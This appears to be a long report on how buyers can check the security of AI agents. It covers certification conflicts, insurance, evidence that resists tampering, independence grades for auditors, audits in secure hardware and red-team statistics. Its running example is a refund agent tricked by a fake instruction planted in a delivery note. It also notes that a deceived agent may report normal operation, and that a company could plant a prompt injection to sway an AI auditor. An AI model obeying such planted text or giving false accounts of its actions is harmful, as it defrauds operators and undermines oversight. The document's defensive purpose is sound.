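AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits its auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and earns money from insurance for certified agents. Security researcher Zack Korman has argued that these roles create conflicts of interest at every step, as Zeltser reports in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Zeltser considers these incentives the most consequential question about the scheme and compares them to the issuer-pays credit ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

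The company that builds the agent pays AIUC every year. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, the host guesses that the price starts in five figures and can reach six, and Kvist says that range is broadly correct. The host is an investor in AIUC, but he still asks the founders difficult questions.

AIUC also helps companies fill the gaps it finds, so it judges the results of its own advice. Dattani says its smallest customer, which had only two or three employees at the start, needed much more of this help than its largest. The help probably improved the customer's security, but ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars those bodies from offering that kind of consultancy.

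Having a separate auditor makes this less serious. Schellman says it works only as an assessor, not as a consultant, and has nothing further to sell that could bias its conclusions. This means a firm that didn't help produce the evidence reviews it. But Schellman still depends on clients who can choose a different auditor, and on AIUC for permission to audit.

### Would losses hurt AIUC?

AIUC's founders answer the comparison with credit ratings by pointing to insurance. Kvist argues in the interview that the rating agency Moody's had only its reputation at stake, whereas AIUC would have "skin in the game". He and Dattani like to cite Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company of 1752, which set rules for safer houses and inspected them, and the insurers who later funded Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on electrical goods.

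The insurers in those examples paid for the fires, but AIUC does not pay the claims on its policies. It is a "coverholder" at Lloyd's of London, which means an insurer authorises it to issue policies on the insurer's behalf. That insurer is Beazley, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Beazley would pay if the retailer's agent gave away $2 million and the policy covered the loss.

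How much AIUC would lose depends on its contract with the insurer, and accounts of that contract differ. Dattani described a plan in which insurers would pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies, so AIUC would receive little or nothing after large losses. Why You Should Join, an admiring newsletter for people looking for startup jobs, describes a commission on the premiums from policies AIUC sells, with a possible extra commission if losses stay low and sales targets are met. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, from a company that sells security testing for AI, likewise distinguishes AIUC, which earns a commission, from an insurer that bears the whole risk.

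As a made-up example, suppose AIUC certifies 100 agents at $60,000 each. Forty of the companies also buy insurance, for an average premium of $50,000. AIUC receives 15% of the premiums, and another 5% if claims are low.

| | Claims of $0.5 million | Claims of $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC's certification fees | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| AIUC's commission on premiums | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
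| AIUC's bonus for low claims | $0.1 million | $0 |
| AIUC's total income | $6.4 million | $6.3 million |
| Insurer's result after claims and commission | $1.1 million profit | $1.3 million loss |

The bad year ruins the insurer's result but costs AIUC less than 2% of its income. Under the arrangement Dattani described, AIUC might lose the whole $400,000, or about 6%. Losses at the 60 certified companies without insurance wouldn't affect its commission. Meanwhile, each company AIUC turns away costs it $60,000 for certain.

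These figures leave out the strongest part of AIUC's reply. Kvist says that after large losses, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. Losing its insurer would be a serious blow to a company that sells certification and insurance together. Beazley also has good reason to examine AIUC's tests, because it is risking its own money. The balance would change if insurance became AIUC's main source of income, which is plausible given that the company's name includes "underwriting".

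But an insurer may take years to discover that a certifier has been too lenient, because liability claims are often slow to arrive, while certification fees come in every year. Neely (2026, *AIUC $40m*) reported in September that AIUC had raised $40 million. Its investors can count new certificates long before they can count claims. Exposure to claims therefore offers some protection against lenient certification, but less than "skin in the game" suggests. AIUC could strengthen this safeguard by publishing how much of its income depends on claims, or by promising to return the certification fee whenever a certified agent causes an insured loss.

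### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

Accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers that issue management-system certificates. They examine a certifier's procedures and staff, and send observers to some of its audits (called witness audits). ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what auditors must know about AI and how the certifier calculates how long an audit should take.

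The rules on audit time matter more than they may seem to, because a certifier can undercut its competitors by sending one person for one day. Gujarat's auditors competed on price until their fees no longer covered the cost of the measurements. An accreditation body that checks audit time makes this harder, but it can't ensure that the auditor uses the time well.

Certifiers pay their accreditation bodies, so the same conflict of interest exists in accreditation. It is milder than in certification, at least in the European Union, because each country has only one national accreditation body and a certifier can't easily switch to a more lenient one. In the United States, certifiers can choose their accreditation body.

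AIUC has borrowed this method for AIUC-1, but it accredits the auditors itself, with no outside supervisor. Sensiba held provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor while its witness audit was under way, which is a sensible way to try out a new assessor. AIUC has also accredited Schellman, the first certifier to be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by ANAB, an American accreditation body. The two approvals are not equivalent, although a buyer might assume they are, because AIUC earns a fee for every agent that goes through its scheme, while ANAB earns nothing from the certificates that Schellman issues.

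### Peer review for SOC 2

The AICPA's peer review programme checks the accounting firms that sign SOC 2 reports. Every three years, an outside accountant examines a sample of a firm's files to see whether it followed professional standards. The firm under review normally hires the reviewer, which creates a conflict of interest, although the programme's administrators have to approve the reviewer and accept the report.

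In 2026, the AICPA became worried about firms that produce SOC 2 reports in large numbers, often using software platforms that collect evidence and draft documents. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the danger as engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for very different clients. A firm that uses the same risk assessment for the retailer and a hospital hasn't examined the risks specific to each.

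In May, the AICPA told peer reviewers that checking one SOC 2 file often won't reveal this problem. Reviewers should ask how the firm uses outside platforms and whether its timelines are realistic. If the risk looks high, they may pull several files, often about five, from different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports. AICPA staff have also planned since June to contact the reviewers of firms with SOC 2 work early in the review. In some cases, a specialist then checks the peer reviewer's conclusions.

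If one in ten of a firm's audits were careless, a random sample of five files would have only a 41% chance of including a careless one. But if the firm copies its risk assessments, comparing any two files may be enough to expose the copying, even when each looks respectable by itself. The reviewer can then judge the work "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its procedures or pay for an outsider to review its finished audits.

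The engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the measurements, which neither peer review nor accreditation does. A peer reviewer who opens the retailer's file will see the auditor's screenshot of the refund limit, but he won't log in to the payment system to check it. If he comes a year later, the limit may have changed anyway. He can find out whether the auditor did the work the standards require, but he could easily miss a false screenshot in a careful-looking file.

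### Licensed verifiers

Some American lawmakers want the state to license private "independent verification organisations" to certify AI developers against safety goals the state sets. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's for "private governance". The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand AI better than government agencies do and can update their standards faster.

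Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law enacted in spring 2026 that creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help companies defend themselves in court but wouldn't protect them completely. California's SB 813 would have let certified developers gain protection from liability for harm, but it failed in this year's session. Virginia has told a state commission to study this approach.

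The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would make the largest AI developers hire licensed verifiers, who would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would typically still choose and pay their verifiers under these plans. The evidence from Gujarat supports this objection, because the auditors there also held government licences. Legal protection could make the problem worse, because a certificate that helps a company win lawsuits is more valuable, and so is a verifier known to be easy to please.

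The state could revoke a licence, and a false report would be riskier if it went to federal overseers than if only customers read it. Connecticut could also remove much of the problem quite cheaply by having the department assign verifiers to companies and collect the fees itself, since there would be no more than five approved verifiers.

Dattani, whose company would compete in such a market, also criticised SB 813 in his interview. He favours private oversight but opposes giving companies "free passes" for the risks they create. This position suits a seller of liability insurance, since a company with a legal shield needs less of it, but he's right that people who can't be sued have less reason to be careful.

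### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a client loses its own money. Developers can still shop around for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that charges too little because it ignores the risk will eventually have to pay for its mistake, while a lenient auditor may never have to.

An insurer, though, has little reason to worry about losses above the policy limit. If the retailer's agent could lose $5 million and the policy pays at most $1 million, the insurer bears none of the other $4 million. It can also protect itself without improving anyone's security, by raising the premium or excluding the most likely kind of theft.

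Insurers also lack the data they would need. Kvist says in the interview that insurers don't know how to price the risks of AI, and Dattani adds that they never see many small losses because companies quietly absorb them. AIUC wants to fill the gap with results from attack tests. That may be the best substitute available, but it makes the insurer's judgement depend on the quality of the tests, which the insurance was supposed to guarantee. Losses may also come all at once, because a single new attack could work on thousands of agents that use the same model.

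Many insurers are currently trying to avoid covering damage from AI. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude it from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The regulators approved more than 80% of the insurers' requests. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of American AI in practice, and that it is "regulating by withdrawal". A legal requirement to carry insurance would amount to a ban if nobody would sell the insurance.

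Specialists have started to fill the gap. In November, the insurer Cowbell launched a separate AI agent liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Armilla AI, another Lloyd's coverholder, draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems when it decides what to insure.

A buyer can use this market without waiting for a law. The payment company could require the retailer to insure itself against theft through the refund agent and to provide a copy of the policy. Neely suggests asking suppliers who insures their agents and what the policy excludes. The exclusions are more revealing, because an insurer that refuses to cover unauthorised refunds after seeing the test results gives the payment company information that no certificate would.

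### Evaluators inside AI companies

The largest AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

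OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

Ordinary audits can also fail when the assessor is honest. An assessor who sees only what the client has prepared can miss the problem, and one who needs the client's permission to publish can find it and have to keep quiet. An evaluator who spends months inside the company has a better chance of hearing about a tool that nobody listed.

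Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement. An evaluator who hopes to keep unusually good access may soften a criticism, just as an auditor may to keep a client. The right to publish makes this less likely, because outsiders can compare what the evaluator wrote with what later comes to light.

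A retailer can't host resident evaluators, and those at Anthropic and OpenAI won't be examining its refund agent. But the evaluators' right to publish is easy to copy. The payment company could insist that the retailer's contract with its assessor allow the assessor to send the full findings directly to the payment company, and to tell it if the retailer ends the assessment early. The retailer could still dismiss an assessor who was about to fail it, but the payment company, its most important customer, would find out.

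## Collecting evidence the assessed company could not have made up

An honest, well-paid assessor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the retailer supplies all the evidence. Evidence of the $200 refund limit could range from a sentence in a policy to a record that the retailer cannot alter. They differ in how hard they are to fake. A manager could write a false policy in a minute, but he would need the help of the retailer's bank to fake a refund record that the bank also holds.

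### Seven kinds of evidence for the refund limit

The table begins with the evidence that is easiest to make up.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The retailer never decided on a limit | Nobody entered the limit in the payment system |
| Interview with the engineer | The staff who run the payment system have never heard of the limit | The engineer is mistaken or lying |
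| Screenshot of the settings page | An honest retailer forgot to enter the limit | The picture is old, edited or from a test system |
| The retailer's own export of its refund log | Refunds above $200 among the records it handed over | Someone left out or changed some rows |
| The assessor's own reading of the live configuration | An old or edited picture | The system displays the limit but doesn't enforce it |
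| A $201 refund that the assessor requests | A limit that exists only on the settings page | The limit was off last month, or another route to the money has none |
| A record in secure hardware or with an outside witness | Later changes to the record and, with secure hardware, false entries from the start | Some refunds never entered the record |

The strongest evidence isn't always relevant to the assessor's question. A refused $201 refund in March is excellent evidence that the refund limit worked that afternoon, but it doesn't show that the limit was off during the November sale. The log covers November, but before exporting the log, the retailer could have removed the rows that showed this.

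The retailer's bank can solve this problem cheaply by sending its own list of the refunds that left the account straight to the assessor, with the retailer's permission. Financial auditors have long asked banks to confirm a client's balance directly for the same reason. The bank's list covers the past year, the test refund covers the present, and neither requires new technology.

Banks don't keep the text of delivery notes or the agent's tool calls, so the retailer has to store those itself. To make later tampering detectable, it can send an outsider a hash of each day's records, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. If someone rewrites March's records in June, they will no longer match the hashes sent in March. This does not detect records that were false when the retailer first wrote them.

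### What documents are good for

The written policy is the weakest evidence in the table that the limit works, but it is still useful for purposes that a refused test refund can't serve.

Documents assign duties to specific people. In its July submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC suggested that the evidence for a high-risk agent include the owner of each control and any exceptions, with their expiry dates. The retailer had no written exception for the November sale, so it depended on somebody remembering to restore the limit. A written exception would have named the engineer responsible for restoring it and the date to do so.

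Writing things down also exposes missing controls. If the retailer lists its risks in one column and its controls in another, it may find no control beside "theft through many small refunds". In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) describes having the AI auditor he was building compare a draft of his paper with his code. The draft described a cap on the number of questions a user could ask, which he had not yet programmed. The auditor reported that the cap was missing, which it could detect only because he had written down what the code was supposed to do.

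Finally, a company can be liable for a false written statement, though this deters only companies that expect someone to check. MORSECORP's inflated security score led to a costly settlement, and the error was easy to demonstrate because the score was a precise number. A buyer should therefore want the retailer to state in the contract that its payment system rejects every refund above $200 that the agent requests, rather than promise "industry-standard safeguards", which would be much harder to prove false.

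### Execution records and the agent's own explanation

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, but a log of that reasoning may be an unreliable audit trail because the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it used. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance warned of this in one of its annexes, yet still recommended recording the reasoning at each decision. AIUC pointed out the inconsistency and asked the Board to recommend execution records instead.

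Suppose the refund agent pays $190 for a parcel that arrived intact, and explains that the customer reported damage and the shop's policy allows a refund. The execution record contains the delivery note the agent had just read, its call to the refund tool with the order number and amount, the login it used, the checks the payment system ran, and the result. An investigator who reads the note will find the fake message from head office, which the agent's explanation may not mention.

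AIUC would keep the agent's explanation only as an unverified supplement. That seems right, because the explanation might help an investigator find the relevant note sooner but cannot prove that the agent ignored the note.

Execution records are more trustworthy only if software outside the agent writes them. If the agent writes its own log, an attacker who controls the agent can add false entries. The payment system should record the refunds, and the order system should record which notes it sent to the agent.

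Many products don't make such records easy to obtain. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found ten that gave detailed traces of their actions and reasoning. Six summarized the reasoning but gave no detailed trace of tool use, which would be more useful to an auditor. Another 12 either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

### Three grades of independence

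Auditors normally treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade it from 0 to 3 in three respects. The lowest of these is the grade for the whole audit. Their scheme also covers audits in which the auditor uses its own AI agent, as auditors increasingly do.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed |
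|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Model, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the agent, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team under the same management | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator, the host or the provider that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company hires and pays | At most a cloud host | A provider that invents records before lodging them with a witness |
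| 3 | Someone other than the company appoints and pays the auditor | No AI component, and the auditor collects its own data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

Suppose the retailer hires a respected outside firm (grade 2). The firm checks refunds with an AI agent that uses the same model, tools and hosting as the refund agent (grade 0), and it reads the platform vendor's logs (grade 1). The audit gets the lowest of these grades, 0, so hiring a more famous firm would not improve it. If the firm instead uses a simple script to request $201 refunds and compares signed logs with fingerprints that an outsider has held all year, the audit rises to grade 2. Like the script, a human assessor who repeats the check herself shares no AI component with the refund agent.

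If a company won't disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1. Without this rule, the companies with the most overlap would have the best reason to keep quiet.

Ghanem and Al-Bander let the lowest grade determine the result because a single weakness in the assessment is enough for a company to get a pass it doesn't deserve. An auditor under the company's control will sign a false report, an auditor that shares the agent's blind spots will miss the same attacks, and altered records can mislead even a good auditor.

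The grades do not measure how much of the activity a record covers. Certisyn, a verification company, found that its own software had saved exactly 8,388,608 bytes from each of 74 web addresses. That was the most the software was set to read, so the rest of each page could have been missing. The retailer could make the same mistake by exporting only the first 10,000 of its 40,000 refunds. Every row would be genuine, but the November sale might be missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the collection finished, what it was meant to cover, and what the collector left out and why.

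### When the auditor fails along with the agent

Shared components can make the agent and the auditor fail on the same attack. If a sentence in a delivery note fools the model behind the refund agent, it will probably also fool a copy of that model that reads the note to check the refund. Ghanem and Al-Bander take their formula for this from reliability engineering, where it describes backup systems that fail together.

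Let *c* be the probability that something they share makes both the agent and the auditor miss a fault. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *c*, each misses it independently with probability *q*, so both miss it with probability *q*². Adding the two cases gives:

P(both miss) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*²

With a common-failure probability of 0.3 and a residual miss rate of 0.2, the two checks both miss 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.328, or 32.8% of faults. Each check alone misses 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, or 44%. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 0.44² ≈ 0.194, or 19.4%.

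In a batch of 1,000 manipulated delivery notes, the agent would fall for 440. An auditor with the same error rate, but whose misses were independent of the agent's, would catch about 246 of those. The auditor that shares components with the agent would catch only 112. A second auditor of the same kind would bring the total to 134, and adding more could never raise it above 140.

Several shared components can contribute to *c*. If they cause joint failures independently of one another, with probabilities *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, then *c* = 1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)… For example, a shared model with a probability of 0.2 and a shared data connector with a probability of 0.125 give *c* = 0.3, the value used above.

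Suppose the auditor switches to another vendor's model but keeps the connector, so *c* falls to 0.125. If the agent and the auditor each still miss 44% of faults overall, *q* rises to 0.36, because failures that used to be shared are now separate. Both then miss the same fault 23.8% of the time. A different model helps considerably here, but the auditor still has the connector's blind spots.

These numbers are only illustrations, and the paper's results also come from a model with assumed parameters, not field data. For instance, Ghanem and Al-Bander consider an in-house audit in which a second agent from the same model family works from the provider's logs. They calculate that this audit would report 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed and that leave a trace in those logs. They assume that 90% of the second agent's misses are shared and that the team reports 60% of what it catches.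 Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that nobody has yet measured these rates for audits of agents.

In the model, an outside firm paid by the company reports 90% of the faults it finds. This assumption looks generous, because Gujarat's pollution auditors failed to report most of the chimneys that broke the legal limit.

The evidence that shared failures are common in general is stronger. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 independently written versions of one program failed together far more often than chance would predict. They also cite a 2026 study by Kohli, which found that nine AI judges from seven model families were together worth roughly two independent votes. Those judges were scoring texts, not auditing agents, but the result is a good reason to doubt an audit that consists only of agreement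 among several AI models.

The calculations also show a weakness in letting the lowest grade set the overall grade. An in-house team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 would report at least 51.6% of faults of any kind, compared with 45.8% for an audit with three 2s, yet it gets the lower overall grade. The three grades don't share a common scale, so a 2 for control is not equivalent to a 2 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and require auditors to publish all three grades, which are more useful than the single number.

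### Reviews of documents and reviews of practice

Independent auditors can differ in how deeply they look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. Its cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor does | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
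|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests one system from outside, reads selected documents and largely accepts the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Repeats some of the company's tests, examines records of decisions and interviews staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
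| 3, high | Several years | Monitors continuously, with full access and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Uses several independent teams, unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for detecting paper compliance. A level 1 auditor tests the system, but learns about the company's practices mainly from what the company writes and says. She can notice that a required document is missing, but not that staff ignore an existing one. A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, so she can find where staff don't follow the documents in the areas she examines.

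At the retailer, a level 1 auditor would read the rule that engineers must restore the refund limit after a sale. A level 2 auditor would pick last November's sale herself, ask who lifted the limit, and look up when it was restored.

Most of this framework is too expensive for a shop. If a thief can take at most $3,000 a day, a $300,000 audit is a poor investment, and the retailer would do better to pay for a few days of level 2 methods on the refund agent alone. Some of the proposal's many contributors also have an interest in more auditing, including staff of several organisations that evaluate AI systems and AIUC's co-founder, Rajiv Dattani.

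In January, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought heavy investment might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 possible late that year.

Giving an auditor more access doesn't make records harder to fake. The auditor could read every file the retailer has and still rely on a log that an engineer edited the night before, so Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the evidence separately from access.

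### Audits in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The chip computes a hash of the program in the enclave and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. An outsider can check this signature, called a hardware attestation, to confirm which program ran. Hardware attestation is unrelated to the accountants' attestation in a SOC 2 report.

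*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses an enclave to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes a result whose signature ties it to that exact model and test. A customer who later uses the model in another enclave can check that it is the one the auditor tested. In the retailer's case, this check would detect the unannounced switch to a cheaper model, but not a new tool or a higher refund limit unless the signature also covered those.

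Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model. The tests worked, but they were slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar machine without one and $0.12 on a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the machine without one and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives the enclave-to-GPU ratio as 21.7, but that is the ratio between the machine without an enclave and the GPU.

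GPUs with a built-in secure mode have since removed most of this performance loss. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that an H100 handled roughly 12% to 21% more work with the secure mode off than with it on. For the newer Blackwell chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software.

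Neither benchmark tested whether the protection works, and Wang and colleagues had switched off Secure Boot, a common safeguard. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. Still, overhead no longer looks like the main obstacle.

Proving what an agent did is harder than testing a model. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that results for secure GPUs still mainly concern keeping data secret, not whether an agent's tool calls are genuine. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), Jin, Duan and colleagues came closer to what a buyer of agents needs. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an enclave with a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and answers. Each answer came with a signed proof that it had passed through the guardrail.

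The researchers then tried to cheat by changing the guardrail's code ten times, the proof 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times, and the verification caught every attempt. The enclave added 34% to response times on average. The server cost 18.5 times as much, but that was still only 19 cents an hour instead of one, or about $1,700 a year.

The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but not that it worked. One guardrail in the experiment recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and an enclave would certify its output whether or not it was correct. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also study it to find ways around the guardrail. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the proof as evidence of safety. *AI Identity* (2026) makes the same point about secure hardware in general, which runs whatever code it receives.

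The method would suit the refund limit better than an AI filter, because a program that rejects any amount above $200 is simple enough to inspect completely. The retailer could run it in an enclave and have it sign a record of every request. Someone might still send refunds by another route, but then the bank's list would contain payments missing from the signed record.

Rowstron's AI auditor is meant for questions that no such simple program can answer. It reads a company's private files and answers each of an outsider's questions with only true, false, unsure or error. With about 40 questions per session, the outsider learns at most 80 bits of information, far too little to reconstruct the files. The auditor and the company both sign a running hash of everything the auditor read.

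Rowstron tried the auditor on the published code behind 21 computer science papers. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. When he secretly paired each program with the wrong paper, the auditor correctly answered every time that the code did not implement the paper. Three other questions called for judgement about the code itself, such as whether it was of production quality. Of the 63 answers to these, 18 changed between the two runs, even though the code was the same. An assessor could trust this auditor to detect a missing refund limit, but should be wary of its answer on whether an existing limit is adequate.

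The experiment only simulated the secure hardware, and the auditor sent the code it read to an outside AI model. A company could also plant a prompt injection in its own files to get a favourable answer. The signed record would preserve evidence of the trick, but someone would have to look for it. Nothing in the design shows that the company actually runs these files.

Trials with real AI companies have been small. Brundage and colleagues mention one in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure GPUs so that neither the model's owner nor the evaluator had to reveal its material. The trial used only small systems that were not in production.

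### What buyers can find in public

Few suppliers of agents publish even ordinary evidence of outside testing. Staufer and colleagues found it for three of the 30 agents they studied: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as its guardrails, test results and known incidents, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Only Claude Code had information of all eight kinds.

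The gaps were largest for business products like the platform the retailer used to build its refund agent. Among business products, 69 of 104 entries were empty, compared with 42 of 96 for chat products. Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than just the model inside it.

The index covers only what companies disclose, but the researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and they could easily have mentioned any unpublished tests then. The companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries.

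The index includes one example of evidence that an outsider can hold. ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 agents that signs each request it sends to a website, and the website can check the signature against a public key. A shop that keeps those requests can later prove that an order came from that agent, whatever the agent's own log contains.

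## Attacking the agent and reading the result

Logs, settings and bank records can show that the refund limit exists and works, but someone has to attack the agent to find out whether a determined thief could get around the limit. In a red-team test, people attack a system with its owner's permission, often using attack software, and report how far they got. This comes closer to measuring protection than any other part of an assessment. But a company can easily arrange a test that its agent is bound to pass, so a buyer needs to know how the testers planned the test and how much a good score proves.

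### Planning the test

The retailer and the testers should agree on a plan before the attacks begin, starting with which events count as harm. If they write only that the agent must not "misbehave", they can end up arguing about whether a confused reply counts. A plan for the refund agent might look like this (the numbers are illustrative).

| Part of the plan | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
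| Harm | Money goes to anyone except the customer who paid; one order yields more than $200 without an employee's approval; a customer record changes; a reply reveals another customer's details; the agent pays a false claim |
| Version | A copy with the live agent's model, instructions, tools and limits, connected to a test payment system |
| Access | Ordinary customer accounts, the agent's full instructions and its list of tools; in a separate exercise, the agent's key |
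| Time | Two testers for ten working days |
| Attempts | At least 200 for each kind of harm, with every failed attempt counted |
| Pass marks | No success for the first four harms; at most 2 in 200 false claims paid; staff notice the attack and pause the agent within four hours |
| Retest | Within 30 days of a repair |

The wording of the harms affects which flaws the test exposes. Because the plan counts the total refunded per order, the test would expose the flaw that lets a customer collect six refunds of $190 on one purchase. It would miss this flaw if the plan counted only single refunds above $200.

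A thief can spend months working out what testers must discover in ten days. Showing testers the agent's instructions makes up for some of that difference, though companies are often reluctant to do so because a real thief wouldn't have them. The separate exercise with the key shows whether the payment system enforces the limits by itself.

The testers should check the payment system to see whether an attack succeeded, because a deceived agent may report that everything went normally. They should also record what the agent tried to do. If it requests a $5,000 refund and the payment system refuses, the retailer has lost nothing, but it has learned that only the refund limit prevented the theft.

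A retest has to repeat each successful attack several times, because language models respond somewhat unpredictably. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found that attacks which had worked in a public competition did not always work again on the same model. If an attack used to succeed half the time, a single repeat has a 50% chance of failing even if the repair did nothing, but five repeats have only about a 3% chance of all failing. The testers should also try new variants of the attack, in case the repair blocks only one form of words, and send some honest refund requests, in case it blocks those too.

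### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers make 5,000 attempts and every one fails. Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of 5,000 attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the agent's true failure rate is about 0.06%. At a higher rate, the testers would probably have seen at least one success. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit.

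A rate of 0.06% sounds reassuring until someone tries very often. At that rate, an attacker with 10,000 tries succeeds at least once with this probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000 = 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%

The 0.05 is squared because the attacker makes twice as many attempts as the testers did. The true probability may be far lower, or even zero, but 5,000 clean tests cannot rule out one as high as 99.8%.

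| Clean independent tests | Upper bound per attempt | Attacker's chance with 100 tries, at most | Attacker's chance with 10,000 tries, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 45% | Nearly 100% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 584,000 | 0.0005% | 0.05% | 5% |

To put an upper limit of 5% on an attacker's chance of success, the testers need about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will make, all of them unsuccessful. They can do that if the attacker types a few delivery notes by hand, but not if the attacker automates the job.

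The upper bounds in the table are also too low, because attempts are seldom independent. Testers commonly reword a modest number of attacks many times. Suppose the 5,000 attempts are 100 versions each of 50 attacks, and all versions of an attack succeed or fail together. The test then has only 50 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 0.06% to about 6%. A report that gives the number of attempts without the number of distinct attacks can make a test look 100 times larger than it was.

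The calculation is unreliable against an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. The bound limits the average success rate of attempts drawn at random from the same pool as the tests, but an adaptive attacker looks for the single attack that works best, which may not be in that pool. If all 50 of the testers' ideas used delivery notes and emails, and the agent also reads product reviews, the chance of success through a review could be 100% without contradicting the test. More attempts from the old pool would not help. Testers can narrow the gap only by adapting their own attacks, and the result still covers only the attacks they were able to devise.

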